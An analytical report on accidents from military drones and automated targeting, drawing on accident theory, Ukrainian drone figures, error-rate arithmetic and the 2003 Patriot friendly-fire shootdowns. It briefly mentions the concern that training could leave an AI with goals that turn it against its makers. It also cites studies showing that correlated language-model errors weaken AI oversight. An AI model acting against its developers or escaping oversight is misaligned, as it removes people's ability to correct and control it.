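# Accidents from Military Drones and Automated Decision Chains

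## What a systemic accident is and why drones and automation raise the question

A systemic accident is unintended harm that arises when several parts of a system interact badly, and no single broken part explains it. The parts can be machines, the people who run them, the organisations behind those people and, in war, the enemy's forces. Sociologists developed the idea by studying nuclear power stations, chemical plants and airliners. It has become a military question because armed forces now buy drones in huge numbers and use software for more of the work between spotting something and firing at it. A systemic accident could lead to catastrophe, even a war that neither side wanted, without a hostile machine or an order to cause it, and while everyone involved was doing their job more or less as instructed.

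No accident on that scale has happened, but smaller ones have. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Extrapolating from such accidents to a much larger one relies on theory, comparisons with other industries and a few near misses.

### Accident, misuse and structure

People have different worries about military AI, and these call for different remedies. One is misuse, where somebody intends the harm, as when a commander sends drones against a crowded market. Another is that training could leave an AI system with goals its makers did not choose, and that it would then act against their wishes. Much has been written about that possibility, but the drone cases mostly do not depend on it. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its users did not want, and harm follows. A classifier can mislabel a tractor as a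 tank, for example, without having any goals of its own. Structural risk is harder to picture, because the machines may work properly and the people may behave sensibly while their situation still pushes them towards disaster.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed structural risk as a category when most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accident. They argued that both labels draw attention to the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Their historical example was the European railways of 1914, which ran as designed. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to start and widen a war that came largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still disagree about how much the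 railways mattered, so the example is more useful as an illustration of structural risk than as an explanation of the war.

That argument suggests a rough test: would the danger fall much if someone better replaced the careless engineer or the malicious officer? If not, the cause is structural. Many events, though, have more than one kind of cause. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars while a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident, but much of its cause was structural, as is usually true of systemic accidents in armed forces.

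Negligence has no obvious place in this scheme. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* put it somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage suits weapons better, because calling a strike an accident then means that the harm was unintended but leaves open whether anyone was at fault.

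Accidents are harder to define in war because weapons exist to do harm. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), offers a workable definition. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It has an accident when it harms people its users did not mean to harm, or does harm at a time or place they did not intend.

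Enemy interference fits the same definition. Jamming drowns out a radio or satellite signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. UNIDIR, borrowing the US Defense Department's wording, counts both as causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes. Jamming is a hostile act, but it can still cause an accident, because the side that jams a drone wants it to miss and usually cannot control where it comes down. If a jammed drone drifts across a border and hits a block of flats in a neutral country, neither the attacker nor the defender chose that target. It would not be an accident if the defender had fed the drone a false position to steer it there.

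A Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 is a borderline case of an accident. Operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, with no radio link back, according to a New York Times investigation that Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarised in October. Software on one drone chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks, but the drone flew into the side of a block of flats instead and exploded near people who had taken shelter, killing three. This account comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The attack was deliberate, and anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in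 a city has accepted that bystanders may die. Yet neither the operators nor the software chose the point of impact. The deaths would count as an accident under UNIDIR's definition, though only in a rather weak sense, and there was little systemic about them.

### The decision chain and the people in it

To destroy a target, an armed force has to sense it, identify it, choose it, approve the strike and carry it out. Soldiers often describe this sequence as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme that comes from the American colonel John Boyd. When machines do some or all of the steps, the sequence is called an automated decision chain. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) go through the military uses of AI one by one and object that the term covers tools with very different weaknesses. Their objection is fair, because a fault in one step needs a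 different fix from a fault in another.

Satellites, drones, radars and acoustic detectors now produce more data than analysts can look at. Products such as MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, merge the feeds so that vision models can detect and track vehicles or buildings in them. Identification then labels each detected object as, for example, a tank, a lorry, an incoming missile or a friendly aircraft. Whoever receives the label cannot tell from the label alone whether it is correct.

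Then a person or software chooses among the candidates. Software can draw up and rank a list of targets, and automation has changed quantities most at this step. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) recounts that such tools helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The Israeli military disputes press descriptions of one of these tools, Lavender, and calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Approval comes next, and a reviewer who used to see one case a week may now have a queue.

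Drone strikes have also become partly automatic. A pilot finds and marks a target, then software flies the drone the last stretch, staying locked on even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described a September 2026 test of seven companies' versions in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six did.

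A standard three-way distinction describes how much a person can still do along this chain. Scharre (2016) sets it out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

- **In the loop:** the machine stops and waits for a person to approve each attack. In June 2026 a Ukrainian interceptor drone destroyed a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, with 95% of the engagement automated and one click from an operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026).
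- **On the loop:** the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it. A Patriot battery in its auto-fire mode works this way. Once the crew brings it to ready, it may engage any threat it has registered, and the crew's part is to watch and intervene.
- **Out of the loop:** nobody can supervise the machine or stop it in time. The Zaporizhzhia drone carried no antenna through which an operator could have called it off.

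These labels describe a person's place in the chain, which is a poor guide to what that person can accomplish there. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel for emergencies. The wheel is a real safeguard when the car moves at walking pace and the driver is attentive, but it offers only the illusion of control in dense motorway traffic. Likewise, a person may click after a careful check or by reflex. The labels also depend on which decision one counts. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station and software chose the object within it. An army can therefore truthfully say that a human decided to strike, even though nobody knew what the drone would hit.

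The longer a failing weapon keeps operating, the more harm it can do. Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm it can do before somebody corrects it or it runs out of ammunition, fuel or time.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The best-known theory of why such failures happen comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he therefore called them normal. A system is complex when its parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so that one failure leads to the next too fast for people to step in. Either condition alone is manageable. A university is complex, for example, but a problem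 in one department can usually wait a few days. Dams are tightly coupled, but how they work is fairly easy to understand.

His model case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, which Scharre retells for a military audience. A leaking seal in the cooling system let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that the reactor needed for cooling. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. That valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one. Each fault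 was small and preventable, but nobody had considered that they might happen together.

Military equipment can surprise its makers in the same way. Eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computers at once when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how the crossing would affect the software.

Vuletić (2026), of Serbia's University of Defence, argues in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* that automation tends to strengthen both conditions. Vuletić imagines a program that combines intelligence from many sources and classifies some ambiguous data as hostile movement. The label appears on a display shared by several levels of command. Each level then treats it as the starting point, and the uncertainty in the original signal is lost. The mechanism is believable, but Vuletić derives it from theory and does not test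 it against data.

High reliability theorists take the opposite view of what organisations can manage. Their theory grew out of work at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1980s, where Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that seemed likely to have frequent disasters but didn't. These included air traffic control centres, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews land jets on a short moving deck amid fuel and bombs. The researchers found that leaders in these organisations put safety first and fund it, and that equipment and people have backups. Crews train all the time and report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, and the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations on seeing something wrong. High reliability theorists accept that the technology is complex and tightly coupled, but they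 don't think this alone determines how often it fails.

The two theories make different predictions for armed forces. If Perrow is right, any force that links fast automated weapons together will have serious accidents at some low rate, however careful it is. Extra safeguards may increase the risk by adding parts that can interact, and the remedy is to slow the system down or disconnect parts of it. If the Berkeley group is right, two forces with identical drones could have very different accident records, and spending on training, error reporting and stable crews would reduce accidents. Both predictions are hard to refute. Perrow predicts rare but inevitable accidents without giving a rate, and researchers who pick organisations for their good records will find good habits there whether or not those habits prevent accidents.

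Some evidence supports each theory. Nuclear power and commercial flying became much safer after the 1970s, largely through the sort of effort that high reliability theory recommends. NASA reduced the errors in its space shuttle software to almost zero, but this took teams of engineers working on about 500,000 lines of code. Scharre points out that the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, too many for that method to work. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear forces. There had been no accidental war, as high reliability theorists would expect, but Sagan found a series of close calls, some involving the safeguards themselves, and his conclusion was closer to Perrow's view.

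An enemy makes both theories harder to apply. Everybody at a power station wants it to run safely, whereas in war, as Scharre stresses, somebody is looking for ways to make the system fail. The failures in Perrow's accidents coincide by chance, which is why they are rare, but an opponent who discovers a harmful combination can cause it deliberately and repeatedly. The system also no longer has a clear boundary, because two opposing automated forces make up one larger system that nobody designed and nobody can test beforehand. This is the basis for the fear of a "flash war", a rapid escalation between machines. High reliability theory is hard to apply because carrier crews become good by repeating the same operation thousands of times under fairly stable conditions, whereas an enemy changes the conditions as soon as it sees a routine. A force under attack also cannot always put safety first,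 because delay gets its own soldiers killed.

Present drone warfare lacks many of the Berkeley group's conditions anyway. Ukraine's drone branch flies over 250 models, some from home workshops, with uneven quality and inconsistent operating procedures, according to *Game of drones* (2025), from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. When the government introduced certification in December 2024, purchases slowed and frontline units waited longer for replacements. Sullivan, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, argues more broadly that secrecy keeps outsiders from checking how military AI performs, that much of the damage from its errors falls on civilians and taxpayers, and that competition rewards whoever fields it first. Under its AI strategy, the Pentagon is to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". An organisation in that position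 will find it hard to learn from small mistakes before it makes a large one. Perrow looks like the better guide to whether systemic accidents will occur, though his theory offers almost nothing on how often.

### How many drones, and how much automation

Ukraine publishes the most about its drones, so the figures here are largely Ukrainian, and many come from officials who are also asking allies for money. OSW put Ukrainian production at about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected more than 4.5 million in 2025. Figures for 2026 vary. A deputy defence minister announced a plan for over 7 million, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026). *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026), from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, reports that the country can build more than 8 million FPV drones alone each year, a type that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. In July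 President Volodymyr Zelensky spoke of 10 million a year, which TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* presents as capacity.

Capacity is what factories could make with enough money and parts. Independent analysts estimated actual output at about 4 million drones in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*. That range seems the more cautious one to use, but it may be too low. By October 2026, the defence ministry's purchasing agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The title of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) presents this as a rise in production, but deliveries to one agency can grow faster than production if the agency takes over purchases that volunteers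 used to make.

Figures for other countries are less reliable. TechRadar cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, and a common estimate that China makes about 2 million, nearly all of them cheap civilian models. The United States has so far focused more on small numbers of expensive aircraft. Hindustan Times reported that the US Air Force ordered two types of uncrewed combat jet into production in June 2026, aiming for more than 150 by the end of the decade at around $30 million each.

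Drone use has grown along with supply. Ukrainian drones made 105,800 successful strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June, and accounted for about 90% of the Russian targets hit, according to defence ministry figures in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov later put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). No outsider can audit these figures, but all of them point to growing use.

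Jamming is a major reason for the shift to AI guidance. OSW cites some estimates that it disabled up to 75% of all drones on both sides in 2024, and a drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres doesn't need a control link for that stretch. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, and that units now use more than 70 different AI and computer-vision systems. The ministry gave no starting number, so AI-guided strikes could still be a small share of all strikes.

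The change has still been quick. In November 2025 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that fully autonomous interceptors did not yet exist, according to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The almost fully automated interception over Kharkiv Oblast came about seven months later. By May 2026 Ukraine was also sending Hornet drones to an approximate area more than 100 miles away and leaving software to find military vehicles there, according to a weapons expert cited in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*.

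The ministry maintains that a human still makes the decision to strike. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, however, Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that its quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Both statements can be true if a human's decision to launch counts as the decision to strike.

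## How small error rates add up across many machines

Ukrainian drones carried out about 200,000 successful strikes in June 2026. At that rate, a mistake that happens once in a million attacks will probably happen within a year. Armed forces publish almost none of the numbers needed for such calculations, so the error rates used here are illustrative unless a source is cited.

### Exposure and base rates

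Let p be the chance that a single encounter ends in an accident. An encounter could be a drone attack, or a radar contact that an air-defence crew has to classify. The chance that it passes safely is 1 − p, and the chance that N independent encounters all pass safely is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one accident is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one accident in a million encounters is about 63%. The average is one accident per million encounters, but some sets of a million will have two or three and others none. With the same p, the chance is about 18% for Ukraine's June total and about 91% for a year at that pace. To keep the chance to 1% over a million encounters, p would have to be about one in 100 million.

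Testing cannot realistically establish a rate that low. After n trials without an accident, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n, so it takes some three million accident-free trials to rule out a rate above one in a million. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, reaches a similar conclusion about software that lives depend on. Ukraine's September trial of last-mile autonomy gave each company three attempts at a moving vehicle, which is enough to see whether a drone can hit the target its pilot marked but far too few to estimate how often it hits something else.

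The error rate p also changes over time, so a measured rate may be wrong within months. Developers commonly split one dataset at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other, so the test covers only the conditions in that dataset. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that accuracy degrades as a war changes its surroundings, or simply when soldiers change uniforms.

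Even if a classifier keeps its accuracy, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose air-defence software watches 10,000 radar tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and is 99% accurate on hostile and harmless tracks alike. It will flag about 10 hostile tracks and about 100 harmless ones (1% of 9,990). Only about 9% of the roughly 110 alarms are real, though an officer who knows that the software is 99% accurate might reasonably assume that 99% are.

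The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common real targets are. If half of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, the same software would raise 4,950 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Crews could therefore learn to trust a system during a mass raid and then be misled by it on a quiet day. Drones such as Ukraine's Hornet, which search for military vehicles far behind the front, may face the same problem wherever civilian lorries greatly outnumber military ones. Engineers can adjust the software to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then usually miss more real targets.

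### When failures share a cause

A false alarm does no harm if a second check catches it. Suppose two checks each fail in 1% of cases. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 cases. But suppose a tenth of each check's failures come from something that defeats both, such as fog or an outdated map. That shared cause alone makes both fail about once in 1,000 cases, ten times as often. Adding a third check with the same weakness would hardly help, because the fog would defeat it too. When one cause defeats several machines or safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

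Separate teams can write versions of the same program that fail together, so taking the majority answer may not avoid the problem, as software engineers once hoped it would. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 programmers each write a version from the same requirements, then ran a million tests on each. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded-software engineers, recounts that many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and that the results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level. The experiment covered only one programming problem, and its conclusion had many caveats. Still, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could confirm independence at very low failure rates, so anyone who multiplies two small rates together is assuming the failures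 are independent.

Studies of language models suggest the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more alike as models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that higher accuracy produces by itself. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such findings depend on the baseline, since two unrelated models will agree more than expected if both fail on the hard questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, however, harder questions made the models only slightly more similar. None of these studies tested target classifiers, but they suggest that an army can't assume a second supplier's model is an independent check. Copies of a single model provide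 no such check, because their errors are perfectly correlated, according to the summary of earlier research in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026).

Shared failures have already stopped military machines. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Three months earlier, the Navy had tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on autonomy software from the American company Anduril. Boats rejected their inputs and idled, and personnel worked through the night to tow them in, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post that draws on the Wall Street Journal. In both cases the boats stopped, which is a fairly safe way to fail, and nobody has yet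 reported a fleet attacking the wrong targets together.

A shared cause of failure can leave a fleet's average number of accidents unchanged but concentrate them in rare, large events. Suppose an army launches 5,000 drones at once, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong object. If the drones fail independently, each mass launch causes half an accident on average. There is a 39% chance of at least one accident, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a billion. Suppose instead that all the risk comes from a single software fault, which is triggered in every drone at once in one launch out of 10,000. The average is still half an accident per launch, but one launch in 10,000 produces 5,000 wrong attacks and the rest produce none. Real fleets probably lie somewhere between the two cases, because drones with identical software still look at different scenes.

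The shared fault also makes a good safety record less reassuring. The army would still have about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 mass launches without an accident. An analyst who treated those launches as five million separate successes would put the error rate below one in a million, when it was actually one in 10,000.

### Damage potential

According to Scharre, a failing weapon's damage potential depends on its inherent hazard, the time between the failure and its correction, and the weapon's rate of fire, ammunition and geographic reach. Inherent hazard includes the warhead and the kind of target, so a weapon that targets people is more dangerous to civilians than one that targets only radars. An autonomous bomber with 40,000 pounds of ordnance has a far higher damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if their software is equally unreliable.

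Scharre compares weapons that attack radars to show how time and reach affect the harm a fault can do. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that somebody has chosen. If a fault makes its seeker mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one, the missile can hit that radar only if it lies within the seeker's narrow view during those minutes. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it finds a radar and then dives into it, can stay up for more than two and a half hours. A Harpy with the same fault could therefore come across a wrong target over a much longer time and a much wider area. Each Harpy can destroy only one target, but a hypothetical reusable drone with several missiles could go on attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, perhaps over thousands of miles. If a person had to approve each shot, that person could stop the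 attacks after the first mistake.

Small attack drones look fairly harmless by this standard, since most carry one small charge and destroy themselves when they detonate it. Scharre instead adds up the damage potential of all the weapons of one type operating at the same time, because a flaw in one is probably present in the rest. If each drone carries a two-kilogram charge, about 9,000 of them would match the weight of the bomber's load, and they could hit 9,000 different places.

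Software flaws are also hard to eliminate. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Rigorous testing has cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at those rates, software as long as the F-35's would contain at least 2,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless.

For single-use drones, the number of wrong attacks depends largely on how quickly people notice the problem and stop launching. Suppose a force launches 600 autonomous drones an hour, each flies for half an hour, and nobody can recall them. About 300 are in the air when a shared fault appears. If commanders need 20 minutes to notice it, another 200 will have taken off. A recall link would reduce the total, but jamming may have disabled the link.

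Scharre thinks people are safer in this respect because they make different mistakes. One soldier may misread a situation badly, but thousands are very unlikely to misread it in exactly the same way. That seems right for errors of perception but less convincing for errors of information, because soldiers share maps, intelligence and orders, and a wrong coordinate in a common database will mislead everyone who uses it.

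### Whether machines make fewer mistakes than people

Automation might still make war safer overall. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban would be premature. A machine doesn't tire or panic, and an uncrewed one can wait for a better look without risking anyone on board. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a study group at Harvard, also says AI could reduce misidentification. It describes warning systems that detect passing civilians or the markings on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack. The report covers what the technology could do but gives no measured error rates for crews or machines.

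Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, but worries about the rare occasion when many fail together. Suppose crews hit the wrong object in 1% of 10,000 attacks a year, and software in 0.5%. The crews make 100 mistakes and the software makes 50. Suppose also that the software has a shared fault that would cause 2,000 more wrong attacks in any year when it appeared. If the yearly chance of that is 1%, it adds 20 mistakes to the average and the software is still better. Above 2.5%, the software is worse. The comparison therefore depends on the probability of an event that may never have happened, which is the hardest number to estimate. Averages also don't reflect timing, and 2,000 wrong attacks in an afternoon could provoke a crisis that 100 spread over a year would not.

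More accurate weapons can lead to more accidents if armies respond to the accuracy by using them more. Software that halves the error rate but triples the number of attacks will cause 50% more mistakes. Sullivan's figures for Israeli targeting in Gaza imply that the number of targets rose roughly 730-fold. The error rate would have had to fall by the same factor to keep the number of wrongly identified targets constant.

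### What the accident records show

Experience seems to reduce some kinds of accident. The US Air Force counts Class A mishaps, its most serious category, per 100,000 flight hours. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reports that three types of large drone had high rates when they entered service, and that these rates fell sharply as crews gained practice, then levelled off. The Reaper had four Class A mishaps in 292,000 hours in fiscal 2017, or about 1.4 per 100,000. The rate for all the service's remotely piloted aircraft was 3.83 in fiscal 2011, according to Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*, which attributes the improvement to better training and design changes. Some of the decline may be due to a change in definition, because the damage threshold for a Class A mishap rose from $1 million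 to $2 million around 2010 and is now $2.5 million.

The improvement may not last. Class A mishaps across all US military aircraft, most of them crewed, reached 54 in fiscal 2024, the most since 2018, before falling to 39 in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. Known weaknesses can also persist in a mature fleet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* reported that the manufacturer of a Reaper lost this way mainly suspected a gearbox ring with a "history of excessive wear and failure". At the time, the Air Force had published Reaper flight mishap figures only through fiscal 2021.

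Operator experience may also matter less than it appears to. *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* examined 60 drone accident reports and found fewer accidents among operators with more hours. But there may be fewer such operators, and one can't calculate accident rates without knowing how much each group flew. The leading cause, at 34%, was faulty design or manufacture, which more operator practice would not fix.

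Outside the United States, the main public source is a database kept by Drone Wars, a British research group. The group's *Accidents Will Happen* (2019) listed just over 250 crashes of large military drones between 2009 and 2018. Its *MoD admits British Reaper drone written off after 2021 crash* reported at least 20 crashes of medium-altitude, long-endurance drones in 2023 and said it was highly likely that others had gone unreported. These counts don't include flight hours, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. War also makes them harder to interpret. Of 21 crashes that Drone Wars added for the first half of 2022, 14 took place in the war in Ukraine, and many of those drones had probably been shot down.

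The database also leaves out small drones, which are now by far the most numerous. Flight hours would be a poor measure for them anyway. In one U.S. Army exercise, 375 drones flew just over 550 hours in total, or about an hour and a half each. About 180 exercises of that size would be needed to reach the 100,000 hours on which the Air Force bases its rates. For a drone that explodes on its target, the number of attacks is a more sensible denominator.

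A more basic limitation is that all these records concern crashes. If a drone flies perfectly but destroys the wrong lorry, the error doesn't affect its flight-safety record. Ukraine publishes totals of successful strikes, but these don't show how many attacks failed or hit unintended targets.

To find out whether automated weapons make fewer such mistakes than crews do, an armed force would have to log every encounter, including those in which nobody fired, and establish afterwards what each target really was. It would need separate figures for false alarms and missed targets, because a single accuracy figure can hide a high rate of either. It would also have to compare software and crews under similar conditions, since software that mostly attacks tanks in open country will look better than a crew working in a town. Each entry should record the software version, because an update can change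 the error rate overnight and make earlier experience a poor guide. It would be safer to begin by running the software beside human crews, without letting it fire, and recording what it would have attacked. A few months of this could give fairly good estimates of the ordinary errors of both, but would probably not reveal a shared fault that appears once in 10,000 operations.

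## How air defences come to shoot at the wrong aircraft

Armed forces rarely publish what their weapons hit by mistake, but air defence is a partial exception. When a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators know what the target was. They can examine the wreckage, compare radar and radio records, and question the crew and sometimes the pilots who ejected. Their inquiries show in unusual detail how people and machines can together misidentify an aircraft.

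### Detecting, tracking and classifying a contact

An air-defence battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. When an aircraft or missile comes into range, the radar picks up a few echoes from it among thousands from hills, rain, waves and birds. Software discards most of this clutter, partly by ignoring slow-moving objects. Many small drones fly no faster than a car, so a crew that wants to see them must lower the speed cutoff, and then birds and balloons appear on the screen too.

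Low-flying aircraft and missiles give air defence crews less warning because the earth's curvature hides them from radar until they are close. A radar can detect an object only out to roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the object in metres. An antenna 15 metres up can detect a jet at 6,000 metres from about 330 kilometres away, but a cruise missile or drone at 50 metres from only about 45. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers those 45 kilometres in three minutes. A propeller drone at 180 kilometres an hour takes 15 minutes, so a single drone may leave the crew more time than a missile. But a small drone's echo can be too weak to detect until the drone is much closer, and hills and buildings can hide it.

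The software then joins successive echoes into a track with a position, speed and heading. It can merge two aircraft into one track, split one aircraft into two tracks, or swap the labels when two aircraft cross. The number of pairs it could confuse rises from 45 with ten contacts to 4,950 with 100, though only pairs that come close together matter. Ideally, batteries, ships and radar aircraft compare their tracks to correct these errors. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the links and track-matching this requires were "simply not there" during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

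Next the software labels the track by comparing its speed, altitude and angle of descent with stored profiles. Engineers can make those profiles broad enough to catch unfamiliar missiles, but then some friendly jets will fit them too. Speed used to be a good way to identify missiles because most flew much faster than other traffic, but a long-range attack drone flies at about the speed of a light aircraft.

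### Identification friend or foe

The crew can also query the aircraft by radio, using identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. Civilian air traffic controllers use the same system to follow airliners. IFF had five modes in 2003, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Every coalition aircraft over Iraq used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Mode 4 is encrypted.

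Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can identify friendly aircraft but not hostile ones. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the codes to fake one. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Its transponder may have failed or hold the wrong codes, or the pilot may have switched it off to avoid giving away the aircraft's position. The interrogator may also be faulty, and airliners don't carry military codes at all.

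Even a low IFF failure rate in 2003 would have meant that most contacts that did not reply were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriot batteries, the main American defence against ballistic missiles, engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If IFF had failed on 1% of the sorties, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine silent missiles, so only about 2% of silent contacts would have been hostile. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 18% would have been hostile. A contact's speed and flight path help to identify it, but a friendly aircraft with failed IFF is then safe only if it is classified correctly. The actual failure rate is not public. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises.

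Small drones weaken IFF further, because most carry no transponder. Fitting one adds cost and weight, and an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may learn something from the transponder. An army with thousands of its own drones in the air must expect most friendly contacts to return no IFF reply. It has to recognise them by flight plans, reserved corridors or radio calls, which work only if the firing unit has received them.

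### Authorising and firing

Rules of engagement set out what a crew must know before it fires and whose permission it needs. They are usually less strict when a missile is heading for the battery itself, because a crew that waits may die. Mislabelling an aircraft as such a missile can therefore leave the crew with fewer checks and less time to catch the mistake.

Crews also have less time to check each contact when many arrive at once. If a careful check takes a minute and 40 contacts arrive in ten minutes, the crew can either spend 15 seconds on each or check ten carefully and leave 30 unchecked. Cheap drones let an attacker do this night after night, so the crew may also be short of sleep. After firing a missile, the crew usually has well under two minutes to discover a mistake, and some missiles cannot be called off.

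### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

About 60 Patriot batteries took part in the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board judged that they had destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged and probably the ninth. They also fired at two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Those were two of their 11 engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing*, an article about the role of software in military accidents, counts three incidents in 12 engagements. In the third, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet. Because the battery was the victim in that case, two of 11 is the better measure of wrong shots by Patriots.

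The record looks much safer when shootdowns are counted per sortie or per observation instead of per engagement. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation was probably around one in a million or lower. Both ways of counting are correct, but a battery commander judging how far to trust a decision to fire needs the engagement rate, because the sortie rate measures how dangerous the flight home was for a pilot.

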